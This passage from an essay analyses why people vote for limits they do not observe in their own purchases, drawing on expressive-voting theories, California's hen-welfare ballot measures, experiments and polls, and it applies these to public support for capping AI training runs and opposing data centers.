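A person who pays for a chatbot may also want a cap on large training runs. If cancelling her subscription would reduce the next run even very slightly, she is in something like the free rider's position, and her critics have a point. If investors would pay for the same run regardless, cancelling would achieve nothing. Nobody can trace one subscription through a company's accounts well enough to tell which is true.

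A developer that calls for a cap while preparing its largest training run so far can't argue, as an ordinary customer can, that its own conduct makes no difference. Only a few companies train models on that scale, so if one held back, total activity would fall noticeably, and its rivals and the government would see it. Holding back alone could still be a mistake if less careful companies took its place.

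## The view that people vote as citizens and buy as consumers

One explanation is that people apply one standard when they vote and another when they shop. The rival view, that people want others restrained, traces a person's vote and her conduct to the same wants. The first explanation has three versions, which differ on whether the voter wants the law she votes for. The philosopher Mark Sagoff thinks she does, and that her vote is a judgement about what the community should do. The economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Loren Lomasky think she is expressing her values, which she can do without practical consequence because one vote almost never decides the result. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks she may just be saying what sounds good.

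### Judgements and wants

Sagoff's best-known example comes from a class he taught about Mineral King, a California valley where the Disney company planned a ski resort. The state proposed a 20-mile highway to the valley, partly through Sequoia National Park. In *The Economy of the Earth* (2007), first published in 1988, Sagoff recalls asking his students how many had visited the valley or expected to while it stayed undeveloped. About six raised their hands. Others complained about mosquitoes and the lack of movies. Many more said they would go if Disney built the resort, yet nearly all of them thought the government was wrong to allow it.

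As consumers, most of these students had no use for the wilderness and would have enjoyed the resort, so they weren't objecting in order to keep other skiers away. Sagoff explains this by distinguishing wants from judgements. *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment* (Keat, 1994) describes a preference as a fact about what somebody wants for herself, for which she needs no reason. A judgement about what is right for the community can be mistaken, and other people can argue with it. Sagoff thinks that adding such judgements to a cost-benefit analysis is like settling a trial by asking the jurors, before they hear any evidence, which verdict they would enjoy most. When surveys ask people how much they would pay to protect some part of nature, many object to the question or name an infinite sum.

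Many economists would say that Sagoff defines preferences too narrowly. Kopp, in *Environmental Economics*, argues that people can have preferences about the state of society, including ethical ones. A student might prefer that Mineral King stay wild even though she will never go there, just as Sen's saver prefers that the unborn be better off. If so, her vote and her choice of holiday come from the same set of preferences, and Sagoff's version is hard to tell apart from the restraint view.

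Keat agrees with Sagoff about cost-benefit analysis but doubts that the conflict is between a citizen and a consumer. He argues that people value both nature and consumption and have to decide as citizens how to balance the two. A voter considering a ban on cheap eggs can ask, as a citizen, whether poor families should have to pay more for food. So even if Sagoff is right about what people express when they vote, they may still consider what a law would cost.

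### Votes that decide nothing

Brennan and Lomasky (1994), in *Democracy and Decision*, argue that rational voters will not consistently vote for the results they prefer. Caplan, in *Expressive Voting*, a set of lecture notes, turns their reasoning into a formula. Slightly simplified, the value to a voter of supporting a proposal is

p × (her gain if the proposal passes) + (her gain from expressing support),

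where p is the probability that her vote decides the result. In a restaurant p is practically one, because a diner who orders chicken gets chicken. In a large election it might be one in a million. Since she enjoys expressing support whether or not the proposal passes, that enjoyment can outweigh a very large loss from the law itself.

Caplan illustrates this with a vote on whether to go to war with a hated enemy. Voting yes makes each citizen feel like a brave patriot, which is worth $100 to her. The war would cost each citizen $100,000 on average. If the chance that her vote decides the outcome is below one in a thousand, the expected cost of voting yes is less than $100, so she votes yes. Everyone reasons the same way, so the country votes unanimously for war and each citizen ends up $99,900 worse off.

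In the equal-stakes model, a unanimous vote for a limit was good evidence that the limit would benefit everyone. If votes are expressive, they are much weaker evidence. The political economist Randall Holcombe concludes, in a book that Econlib's *Following Their Leaders* discusses, that such votes don't show which outcomes people want.

An expressive voter can be sincere. *A Note on the Empirical Adequacy of the Expressive Theory of Voting* (Hudelson, 1987) quotes a 1985 article in which Brennan and Lomasky described voting as "an outlet for one's moral sentiments", and people can hold such sentiments wholeheartedly. The sentiments can also be unkind. *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2019) reproduces a passage from Brennan and Lomasky's book in which they expected low-stakes voting to encourage "extremes of expression, both altruistic and malicious", and thought secrecy might particularly encourage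 the malicious kind.

The flexibility of expressive voting theory is a weakness. Hamlin and Jennings (2009), in *Expressive Political Behaviour*, are sympathetic to the theory but accept that theorists have not agreed on what voters express. It might be identity, moral belief or a response to social pressure, and a theorist who can choose among these after seeing the result can explain almost any vote. Hamlin and Jennings also point out that expressing a value and wanting an outcome often lead to the same choice. A woman who votes against hen cages to express her concern for hens probably also wants the hens out of the cages.

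In his notes, Caplan also reports an objection from his colleagues Robin Hanson and Tyler Cowen. Suppose a law would cost a voter $1,000 and she has a one in 100,000 chance of deciding the vote. Supporting the law costs her one cent on average. Nobody feels generous after giving a cent to charity, so she has no reason to feel generous after voting for the law. Caplan replies, based on introspection, that Brennan and Lomasky's description is truer to how people think. People often seem proud of votes that cost them nothing, but anyone whose introspection differs from Caplan's has little reason to be persuaded.

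### Saying what sounds good

Psychologists call people's tendency to give answers that sound good instead of true ones social desirability bias. In *The Public Goods Model vs. Social Desirability Bias*, a post on his blog Bet On It, Caplan imagines a good that nobody buys but everybody praises and votes to fund. Most economists would call it a public good, which benefits people whether or not they pay for it. They would explain the votes the same way the restraint view explains support for limits, except that people would be voting to make everyone pay rather than abstain.

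Caplan argues that people would behave the same way if they didn't value the good at all. They wouldn't buy it, since they didn't want it, but they would praise it because praise sounded kind and vote for it because voting is "just a special kind of talking". His real-world example is teenage marijuana use, which many people complain about and hardly anyone pays to discourage, though most democracies punish it. The complainers may sincerely care but each leave the expense to others, or they may barely care.

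Caplan suggests separating the two explanations by looking at where people choose to live. People who really want what a government provides should move to the area it governs and drive up house prices, while those who only like praising it should move away. This test could work for parks or policing, whose benefits are local, but not for farm animals. Moving to California doesn't help hens, and anyone who moves there has to pay its egg prices, so a sincere supporter of its egg laws has no more reason to move than an insincere one. Caplan guesses that both explanations are partly right.

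### California's eggs

In November 2008, about 63% of California voters approved Proposition 2, which required farmers to give laying hens enough room to turn around, lie down, stand up and stretch their limbs. At the time, 90 to 95% of the eggs Californians bought came from hens in small cages, according to the agricultural economist Jayson Lusk in *Why don't people vote like they shop?* The vote-buy gap is the difference between the share of people who vote to ban a product and the share who avoid buying it.

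The 2008 law was weaker than a ban on cages, though people often describe it as one, and regulators later accepted larger cages. It also applied only to farmers in California, so a voter could support it and expect to keep buying cheap eggs from other states, until the legislature passed a law in 2010 to stop their sale.

Proposition 12, which passed in 2018, is a better test because it banned the sale of eggs from hens in any kind of cage. In *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap*, Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025) report that 61% of voters approved it, while only 14% of the eggs sold in the state were cage-free.

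By then Californians had been paying for the earlier law for nearly four years. Vukina and colleagues cite an estimate by Mullally and Lusk that eggs cost about 22% more in 2014–16 than they would have without it. Yet support for the stricter measure was only about two points lower than for the first. Some voters may not have connected the price with the law, but most of them probably would not have changed their minds as soon as eggs became more expensive.

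Michigan had a similar vote in 1976. According to Vukina and colleagues, 64% of voters approved a compulsory deposit on beer and soft-drink containers, when returnable containers made up less than 15% of beer purchases and less than 25% of soft-drink purchases.

Like separate polls on masks and mandates, these totals don't prove that anyone voted against what they themselves buy, because some voters are vegan and many shoppers don't vote. WATTAgNet's *Do voters know the increased cost of cage-free eggs?* cites industry research that 94% of American households buy eggs, so vegans are unlikely to explain much of a 47-point gap. A researcher would have to observe the same people shopping and voting to be sure.

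### An experiment with cookies

*An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (Paul, Lusk and colleagues, 2019) compared people's purchases with their votes, using real food and real money. Each participant first chose between buying a cookie made with cage-free eggs, a cheaper cookie made with eggs from caged hens, a snack with no animal products, or nothing. Participants then joined groups of roughly five or fifty people and voted on whether to ban the cheaper cookie for everyone in their group. If the ban passed, the whole group shopped again without that cookie.

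In the control condition, about 80% of the people who had chosen a snack with caged eggs voted to ban such snacks. They supported the ban without abstaining themselves, and it would bind them within minutes. The ban also had a real downside. In *Why don't we vote like we shop?*, his account of the experiment, Lusk reports that 22% to 43% of people who had bought a cookie before the ban, depending on the condition, bought none afterwards.

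Paul and colleagues varied the conditions to find out why people voted this way:

- **Knowledge.** Shoppers may not realise that they are buying caged eggs. Clear information about the eggs in each cookie gave this idea some support, but even then the share who voted for the ban was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the cage-free share of purchases.
- **Bandwagon.** People may vote the way they think others vote. Vukina and colleagues report that the experiment gave this some support too.
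- **Group size.** A ban in a group of fifty spares more hens than a ban in a group of five, and each vote is less likely to decide the result. Both the public-good explanation and the expressive one therefore predict a larger gap in the larger groups. The gap was larger in the small groups.

Even the support for the knowledge explanation was weak. Andrew Paul's thesis on the experiment, *Experiment on the Divergence in Consumer and Voting Behavior*, concluded that the data did not strongly support any of the hypotheses. Lusk writes that the remaining possibility is that people simply have different preferences when they vote, which is close to Sagoff's view. But this possibility remains only because the other explanations were poorly supported, and the experiment did not test it directly.

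Lusk had earlier asked ordinary Americans to explain the 2008 gap in their own words. Nearly half had no clear answer. Of all respondents, 27% thought that shoppers didn't know what they were buying, 14% mentioned price, and 8% said something like "people vote as citizens and buy as consumers." Hardly anyone mentioned free riding. That counts slightly against the restraint view, although people can respond to an incentive they wouldn't think to describe.

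### Prices and precincts

Vukina and colleagues think that economists gave up on the public-good explanation too quickly. In their model, a shopper minds every dozen caged eggs that anybody buys, by an amount worth λ dollars to her. Cage-free eggs cost d dollars more per dozen. If N other people buy caged eggs, she

- buys cage-free eggs if λ is greater than d
- votes for a ban if λ is greater than d ÷ (N + 1).

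A shopper pays the same extra amount per dozen, d, whether she chooses cage-free eggs or a ban requires them. Her own choice prevents the sale of one dozen caged eggs, while the ban prevents the sale of N + 1 dozen, where N is the number of other people who buy caged eggs. In California in 2018, the average price difference was $1.37. If 99 other people buy caged eggs, preventing the sale of each dozen must be worth $1.37 to her before she switches, but only 1.4 cents before she votes for the ban. Anyone who values it between those two amounts is a non-abstaining supporter, who votes for the ban but still buys caged eggs.

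In a whole state N is so large that anyone who minds at all votes yes. Suppose that a share r of people don't care about caged hens and that everyone else's concern is spread evenly between zero and h dollars. The gap is then roughly

(1 − r) × d ÷ h.

In the average precinct, 62% voted for Proposition 12 and 15% of the eggs sold were cage-free. The formula fits those figures if 38% of people don't care and the most concerned would pay $1.81 to prevent the sale of one dozen caged eggs. Halving the price difference would then leave the vote unchanged but raise the cage-free share to about 38%, which would halve the gap between them.

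The model goes wrong when N is very large. It implies that someone who would pay a cent to stop one stranger from buying caged eggs would pay $100,000 to stop ten million, which almost nobody would do. People's concern presumably levels off long before that, so the cost of a ban should matter more to their votes than the model implies.

To test the model, Vukina and colleagues matched votes in 18,837 precincts with egg sales in local stores. The gap was larger where the price difference was larger. It was smaller where more voters belonged to right-leaning parties, which they used as a proxy for not caring about caged hens. Price had a small effect. An increase of one standard deviation in the price difference went with a gap about one point wider, and the same increase in right-leaning registration with a gap about 11 points narrower. (The paper gives the second figure as 0.11 percentage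 points, but it measures shares as fractions.)

They regard these results as broadly supporting the public-good explanation, but Sagoff, Brennan, Lomasky and Caplan would all have expected them too. The gap is votes minus purchases, so it tends to be wider where cage-free eggs cost more, because shoppers buy fewer of them there whatever they think about when they vote. It tends to be narrower among conservatives because they are less likely to vote for animal welfare laws.

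The evidence on how concern is distributed is weaker still. The model implies a smaller gap where people's concern for animals varies more, and Vukina and colleagues used variation in income and education as stand-ins for variation in concern. Income inequality had a tiny effect. Their education index is higher when more people have the same level of schooling, so its negative coefficient seems to mean that the gap was smaller where people's schooling was more alike, the opposite of what the model implies.

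They also could not test the effect of group size, because the whole state voted on one law. *Cost of Animal Welfare Regulation, Ballot Initiatives, and the Vote-Buy Gap* (Vukina 2022), an earlier summary of the research, reported a larger gap in precincts with more registered voters. The 2025 paper drops that claim, since a ban covers the same number of hens whichever precinct a voter lives in.

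### What would tell the explanations apart

The vote and the purchase look alike under every explanation, so the useful evidence is what happens when the conditions of the vote change.

| Change | Restraint view | Sagoff | Brennan and Lomasky | Caplan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote is more likely to decide the result | No effect | No effect | Less support from people who would lose by the law | Less support from people who don't want the law |
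| Nobody can see how people vote | No effect | No effect | Unclear, perhaps more malice | Less support |
| The rule covers a larger group | More support, up to a point | No clear effect | More support, because each vote matters less | More support from people who don't want the law |
| The law costs the voter more | Less support | Less support if she thinks the cost is bad for the community | Little effect in a large electorate | Little effect unless the cause begins to sound bad |

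Group size in the cookie experiment greatly changed a voter's chance of casting the deciding vote. If each of the other voters has an 80% chance of supporting a ban and a simple majority decides, one vote decides the outcome about 15% of the time in a group of five and about four times in a million in a group of fifty. Brennan and Lomasky's theory implies that people should be more willing to vote for the ban in the larger group, and they weren't. But very little was at stake. If losing the cheap cookie costs someone a dollar, a vote for the ban costs her 15 cents on average in the small group, and she might happily pay that to feel humane. A fair test would need a law that could cost the voter hundreds of dollars.

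The same result counts slightly against the restraint view. Under Vukina and colleagues' formula, when everyone else buys the caged cookie, a person in a group of five supports the ban if she would pay more than a fifth of the price difference to prevent the purchase of one caged cookie. In a group of fifty, a fiftieth is enough. Only people whose amount falls between those two should vote differently in the two groups, and there may not have been many of them. That could explain why the gap didn't grow, but not why it shrank.

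An online experiment on sharing money had a result more favourable to the restraint view. *Preferences for Giving Versus Preferences for Redistribution* (Mollerstrom, Strulov-Shlain and Taubinsky, 2021) compared groups of 4 people with groups of 200. People in the large groups were less willing to give voluntarily, but just as willing to vote for redistribution across the whole group. The gap between voting and giving therefore grew with group size, as the restraint view predicts, and it grew because people gave less. If people had been voting expressively, they should have voted more generously in the groups of 200, where one vote hardly mattered.

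The secret ballot is a problem for Caplan, because Californians had nobody to impress when they voted on eggs, and both measures still won more than 60%. Perhaps people like to sound good to themselves, or want to be able to tell their friends truthfully how they voted. But if a private vote counts as talk, it is hard to say what evidence would show that a voter meant it.

On this evidence, the claim that people vote for bans only because a single vote has no consequences for them looks weak. Neither Sagoff's version nor Caplan's has been tested directly. The restraint view explains the egg votes without assuming that people have two sets of standards, but the cookie experiment weakens the case for it.

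Suppose a woman uses a chatbot every day and votes for a cap on large training runs, which would bind AI developers and not her. On Sagoff's account, she is judging that society should not build more powerful systems yet. Her daily use shows only that she finds the current one handy, and someone who disagrees with her should argue about the danger. On Brennan and Lomasky's account, she is expressing caution, or dislike of technology companies, and might vote the same way even if she would lose more from the cap than she thinks the safety is worth. She has even less reason to weigh that loss when answering a pollster, because a poll decides nothing. On Caplan's account, she is repeating what responsible people say about AI and would be quietly relieved if the cap failed. On the restraint view, she wants what she votes for, which is for the developers to stop. Her vote and her subscription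 would be the same in all four cases. A poll that states a price does more to distinguish these cases, but it would be more informative to ask how she would vote if hers were the deciding vote and the cap would double her bill.

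## The view that support is easy because someone else is bound

On the restraint view, a citizen accepts a limit on her own conduct in exchange for a limit on everyone else's. A cap on AI training would not limit her conduct, because only AI developers would have to obey it. She can therefore support the cap without wanting to be restrained herself.

People can sensibly support a limit that places no burden on them. Villagers downstream of a tannery may want to ban it from dumping waste in the river although none of them owns a tannery, and nobody calls them hypocrites. But an outsider can learn little from their vote about how bad the waste is, because people who lose nothing from a ban will vote for it whether the waste is poisoning them or merely smells.

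The fact that a law binds someone else can't fully explain why citizens support it. It removes a reason to oppose the law but doesn't give them a reason to want it. Most people don't keep falcons, for example, but they aren't campaigning to ban falconry. A citizen who supports a cap must also think that training large models does some harm, or dislike the companies that do it.

### A model with unequal stakes

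The equal-stakes model gave everyone the same appetite for the activity. To let people differ, give each person a stake, x, which measures how much the activity is worth to her:

payoff = xa − a²/2 − h × (average activity of the others)

With no rule, she chooses a = x. The numbers below are invented, like the earlier ones. Suppose the activity is using an AI tool at work, so a limit would bind employees. Eighty percent of them are light users with a stake of 0.5, 20% are heavy users with a stake of 1, and h is 0.3.

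At any limit L below 0.5, everyone does exactly L. A small increase in L changes a light user's payoff at a rate of 0.5 − L − 0.3, which reaches zero at L = 0.2. Light users are the majority, so a limit of 0.2 wins the vote.

A heavy user prefers a limit so loose that it affects only heavy users. Above 0.5, raising L increases the activity of just a fifth of the population, so each unit increase adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the harm she suffers, instead of 0.3. Her best limit is 1 − 0.06 = 0.94.

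The average stake is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, so the limit with the highest total payoff is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3.

| Limit | Light user's payoff | Heavy user's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (total ban) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 (light users' choice) | 0.020 | 0.120 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 (highest total) | 0.015 | 0.165 | 0.045 |
| 0.94 (heavy users' choice) | −0.051 | 0.322 | 0.023 |
| None | −0.055 | 0.320 | 0.020 |

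The majority sets too strict a limit because each light user counts her own small loss and ignores the heavy users' larger one. Tightening the limit from 0.3 to 0.2 makes her 0.005 better off and each heavy user 0.045 worse off. Even so, the population is better off with the majority's limit than with none. Light users are also voting to restrain themselves here, since they would do 0.5 without a limit. They are therefore non-abstaining supporters, as the restraint view describes, though they give up less than others do.

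A person with no stake (x = 0) doesn't do the activity, so she gives up nothing under a limit and gets only harm from the activity. She therefore votes for a total ban, however small the harm is. Suppose 80% of the population are like her and the other 20% have a stake of 1. With h still at 0.3, the best limit is 0.7, but the majority votes for zero. Each person with no stake gains 0.06 from the ban and each active person loses 0.44, so the population is worse off on average than with no rule. The ban would be better than no rule only if h were above 0.5, and it would be the best possible rule only if h were at least 1.

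*Incentives or Disincentives?* (Alexander, 2017) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which a government can fine people who fail to do something useful or reward people who do it. When most voters are outside the group affected, as with a policy that applies to one industry, they want higher fines and lower rewards than would be best for everyone, because they would help pay for the rewards but share the revenue from fines they can never incur. This suggests that voters would rather fine companies for training large models than pay them not to.

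People seem to like the idea of a share in the proceeds. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* reports a June 2026 survey in which adults selected the AI policies they wanted. A tax paired with a dividend came first, at 39.9%, while 8.7% wanted policymakers to do nothing. But revenue from fines is unlikely to explain much support for the laws now in force. The maximum fine under California's AI law is $1 million, less than three cents per Californian.

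Nearly all voters have no personal stake in a cap that binds only developers, but a limit on use would divide them. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51% of Americans had used AI to research something they were curious about, 27% to analyze data, 20% for medical advice and 5% for companionship, while 27% volunteered that they had never used it. Someone who relies on a chatbot for company would lose far more from a ban on chatbots than someone who once asked one for a recipe, and people who have never used one would lose nothing directly.

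### What citizens gain from other people's AI

Some of the villagers may work at the tannery, and closing it would then cost them their wages. Citizens also gain from AI models that they have no part in training. The models may make services cheaper or help researchers find new medicines, and many pension funds own shares in AI companies. Let g be what a person gains per unit of other people's average activity. Then only the difference between h and g matters:

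payoff = xa − a²/2 − (h − g) × (average activity of the others)

If g is 0.2, the light user in the first example votes for a limit of 0.4 instead of 0.2. If g exceeds h, she wants no limit. A person with no stake switches directly from a total ban when h exceeds g to no limit when g exceeds h.

A cap on training can therefore be expensive for someone who has never trained a model. Suppose a woman has $100,000 in a pension fund that keeps a tenth of its money in AI and chip companies, and a cap would reduce the value of those companies by 30%. She would lose $3,000, enough to pay for a $20-a-month chatbot subscription for more than 12 years. She might well never connect the loss with the cap. So the view that support is easy because someone else is bound may describe what voters notice more accurately than what they would pay.

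Polls roughly show how many people think h is greater than g, but not how much greater they think it is. The Washington Times (2026) reports an NBC News poll from February and March in which 57% of registered voters thought the costs of AI outweigh its benefits and 34% thought the opposite. Opinion varies with the subject. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) describes a Fox News poll in which 63% said AI mostly hurts privacy and 13% said it helps. The split was 42% to 27% on the national economy, and the gap was only five points on people's daily lives. Opinion was more favorable on medical research. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from February and March 2026 found that 57% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect there and 16% a negative one.

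A voter can think that AI does more good than harm and still want a limit on it. The model rules this out because every unit of activity in it does the same amount of harm, but the next generation of AI systems could be much more dangerous than the last. Suppose instead that a citizen gains 0.3 per unit of developers' activity and that the total harm to her is half the square of that activity. At an activity of 0.5 she gains 0.15 and loses 0.125, so AI is good for her on balance. She would still vote to reduce activity to 0.3, because that raises her net gain from 0.025 to 0.045.

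Some people seem to be optimistic about AI and still want more regulation of it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 43% of the people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive also said that the government had done too little to regulate it. Only 7% of the 1,330 respondents were that optimistic, so the true share could be ten points higher or lower than 43%. A question about whether AI's benefits outweigh its harms covers the technology as a whole, so the answer doesn't show what someone thinks of the next training run.

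### Who supports limits

If people support limits because they have nothing to lose, support should be strongest among those with the least to lose. If they support limits mainly because they fear AI, support should be strongest among the most afraid. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) uses data that bear on both ideas, from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey of 1,099 American adults, conducted from May to July 2023.

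Respondents rated their agreement with a series of statements from 1 to 7. Three statements were about slowing AI development through public campaigns or government regulation. Three more were about bans: a ban on developing artificial general intelligence smarter than humans, a worldwide ban on sentient AI, and a worldwide ban on data centers large enough to train smarter-than-human AI. The data-center ban is unusually close to a cap on large training runs because it depends on the size of the facility. Agreement with it averaged 4.64, slightly above the midpoint, and the other two bans scored about the same.

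Perceived risk was by far the best predictor of support. Bullock and colleagues measured it by asking people how likely AI was to cause human extinction and whether it might harm them, other Americans or future generations. Among people alike in age, sex, income, politics, trust and several other respects, an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers are spread) in perceived risk went with an increase of 0.49 standard deviations in support for slowing AI and 0.59 in support for bans.

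Trust mattered less. People who trusted AI systems were less supportive of both policies, and people who trusted AI companies were less supportive of slowing development, though not of bans once Bullock and colleagues accounted for perceived risk. Support for both policies was higher among people who trusted government and slightly higher among older people.

The result for exposure to AI is the closest to a test of whether people with less to lose support limits more. Bullock and colleagues measured exposure by combining how often people used AI with how often they saw news or stories about it. When they controlled only for demographics and politics, greater exposure predicted less support for slowing development, by 0.16 standard deviations, but did not predict support for bans. This may be because people resist a limit when they expect to notice it. Slowing development could have delayed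 the next version of a product that frequent users liked. A ban on building AI smarter than humans was the harsher policy, but it took nothing away from them because nobody in 2023 was using such an AI.

That reading relies heavily on a small effect. Frequent users also trusted AI more and feared it less. In a version of the analysis that included trust and risk, with a single question on trust in government, exposure no longer predicted support for either policy. (The main version has a positive figure for exposure and slowing, but that figure and its test statistic are identical to those for government trust, so it is probably a misprint.) Using AI may make people less afraid of it, or people who aren't afraid may use it more. A single survey can't show which, or that fear causes support. Someone who dislikes AI may agree with any statement that sounds critical of it.

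In their survey of seven countries, Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who saw AI as risky were more likely to think it needs regulation, as were people with higher incomes. They found no link with trust in government. Bullock and colleagues did find one, perhaps because their main measure of trust included whether people thought governments had the power to regulate AI.

Two of their other results count against the idea that people support limits because the limits bind someone else. People who expected AI to affect them personally preferred safety over innovation more strongly, although Lundgren and Tallberg don't say whether these people expected to benefit or suffer. The preference was also about as strong for AI in the workplace as for AI in policing and in war. Few people will command an autonomous weapon, but many use AI at work and might find a safety rule there inconvenient.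 This comparison is an imperfect test, because employers rather than workers would have to obey most workplace rules.

A third result points the other way. Respondents with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job still preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly than everyone else. They probably own more shares and get more use from AI at work, so they may have more to lose from a limit. Or they may read different things about AI.

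### Polls that state a cost

Telling people what they would give up under a limit is a more direct way to test whether they support it only because it seems to require no sacrifice. Several pollsters have done something like this, and large majorities still chose the cautious option.

Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a Gallup survey in which 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to build AI slowly and get it right the first time even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% wanted speed even if that led to mistakes.

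But not everybody sees slower AI development as a drawback. Most adults in the AP-NORC survey already thought that AI was developing too quickly. When they are asked whether they would accept safety rules "even if" AI slows down, the supposed drawback is something they would welcome.

Losing the lead to China is a better test, because most Americans would mind. In the same Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59% of the sample must therefore have wanted both safety rules and national advancement, and they could hold both views without conflict unless told that the rules would make the country lose its lead. How much people care about the lead is less clear. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that 37% rated its importance at 10 out of 10 and 72% gave it at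 least 6. The Pew Research Center (2026), which used verbal answers instead of a numerical scale, found that only about four in ten called it extremely or very important, while 22% said it was not too important or not important at all.

Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports on an April 2026 poll of 2,702 registered voters by the polling company Change Research. A majority wanted stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. Support was weaker among Republicans than Democrats, but more Republicans favored the rules than opposed them. In another Change Research poll a year earlier, a majority wanted to keep America's lead, and a majority wanted stricter rules even if those made American companies less competitive. So indifference to the race probably doesn't explain why voters chose safety in 2026.

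A Fox News poll that also mentioned China is less informative. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage the risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Voters weren't told that careful development would mean falling behind, so they could choose it and still expect to stay ahead. An older report by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, concluded that the threat of Chinese leadership could weaken support for restrictions, though only a minority favored rapid development even then.

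For *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation had 1,202 adults read briefings and arguments for and against proposed regulations before giving their views. Experts from each side had reviewed the material. One proposal would require AI programs to pass a government test before anyone could use them for decisions that greatly affect people's lives, such as those in hiring and healthcare. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against such rules convincing, including the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation. More people, 77% to 84%, found the arguments in favor convincing, and 79% ended up supporting the tests. Many people evidently accepted that regulation has drawbacks and still wanted it.

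In Britain, *UK Compass*, a report based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 adults, set safety against economic opportunity in six policy areas. The public chose safety in all six, including access to National Health Service data, where that choice could mean giving up opportunities such as medical research.

These results weaken the claim that support depends on people thinking a limit has no drawbacks, but they can't show how much support falls when a drawback is mentioned. To measure that, a pollster would have to split the sample at random, mention the drawback to only one half, and compare the answers. Going by their sponsors' descriptions, none of the American polls above did this. Nor did any name a sum of money or a particular service that people would lose. Agreeing that AI may develop "more slowly" is much easier than agreeing to pay $15 more a month. Nearly all the questions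 were also about safety rules or the pace of development, so we can't infer from them how many people would accept the same drawbacks for a hard cap on training.

In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, which varied the proposals at random, the preference for safety was 12 points, much smaller than Gallup's 80% to 9%. The formats are too different to compare directly, but support may well be weaker when safety is one of several features of a proposal than when a question is only about safety.

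People may also put up with more than we expect. After several years of paying more for eggs, Californians voted for stricter hen-welfare rules by nearly the same margin as in the earlier vote. It is unclear whether people would be as patient with a cap on AI development that delayed a cancer drug, and they might never learn that the cap had caused the delay.

### Data centers

AI development already affects some people directly, because companies want to build data centers near their homes. A data center can be noisy and uses a lot of electricity, which local people fear will raise their bills. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 49% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area, 21% were in favor and 30% were neutral. Strong opponents made up 31% of all respondents. Only 14% expected AI to have a positive effect on household utility costs. Verasight found in June that 53.9%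 of adults were worried about the health effects of AI data centers and 12.8% were not.

Many people who oppose a data center nearby use AI themselves. In the Annenberg survey, 67% of respondents had used AI at least a few times in the past month, so at least 16% must have both used it and opposed a data center nearby. A local ban would bind the company that wanted to build, but these users could keep using chatbots that run in other people's neighborhoods. The company could also put the same chips in the next county, which is leakage. This is a strong example of people supporting a rule because the burden falls elsewhere.

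Yet the noise and the bills may not be the main objection. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, support for a local ban fell sharply when the alternative was a data center with guardrails: safety requirements, security standards, transparency rules, protections against extreme risks, and job protections such as retraining. None of these would make a data center quieter or reduce anyone's electricity bill. The drop therefore suggests that many people who would block a data center are worried about what the AI inside it will do, although some may just have disliked the sound of "no AI-specific rules". The voters who would still block it could be objecting to the building, to AI in any form, or to both. A developer might win over those who object only to the building by paying their electricity bills or choosing a site in the desert, and they would then have no particular reason to care how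 large a model it trained there.

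## Do people want a ban because others use AI? Evidence from parents

Unlike a cap on training runs, a ban on AI in schoolwork would restrict ordinary families. Teenagers would have to obey it, and their parents would give up any advantage they think AI gives their children. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments that tested whether parents pay for AI because other people's children use it, and whether the same parents would prefer that no student used it.

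### The price of keeping up

In spring 2025, the researchers recruited 993 American parents of children aged 13 to 18 for the main experiment through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. About 95% of the parents said their teenager used AI tools, and 39% said their teenager used them frequently.

The researchers offered parents a three-month subscription to the paid version of the chatbot Claude, worth $60, for their teenager to use. Each parent stated the most money she would give up to get it. One parent in every hundred would actually receive either the subscription or cash. A computer would draw a random cash bonus, and she would get the subscription if her stated amount was higher than the bonus and the cash otherwise.

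Under these rules, a parent does best by telling the truth. Suppose the subscription is worth $25 to her. If she says $40 and the bonus turns out to be $30, she gets the subscription when she could have had $30. If she says $10 and the bonus is $15, she gets $15 when she could have had the subscription. Her answer determines whether she gets the subscription or the bonus but doesn't change the size of the bonus, so she gains nothing by lying. Economists call this the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method.

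Each parent gave four answers, one for each possible share of other teenagers in her state who used AI: 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Only the answer for the share closest to the actual one would count, and the researchers estimated the actual share from their own survey. It was above 70% everywhere except South Dakota, so the 80% answer nearly always counted. But the parents didn't know that, and they considered all four shares quite possible.

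On average, parents named $1.83 more for every ten percentage points of peer use. The amount rose by more than 60%, from roughly $17 when 20% of other teenagers used AI to $28 when 80% did. Because the researchers counted any answer above $60 as $60, an average of $28 means that fewer than half of the parents were willing to pay the full price, even at 80% peer use.

A parent who sees four boxes labelled 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% may guess that the researchers expect her answers to rise. Bursztyn and colleagues think this is unlikely, because support for a ban did not rise with peer use in their later experiments. However, each parent in those experiments saw only one level of peer use, so she had no row of boxes to suggest that her answers should rise.

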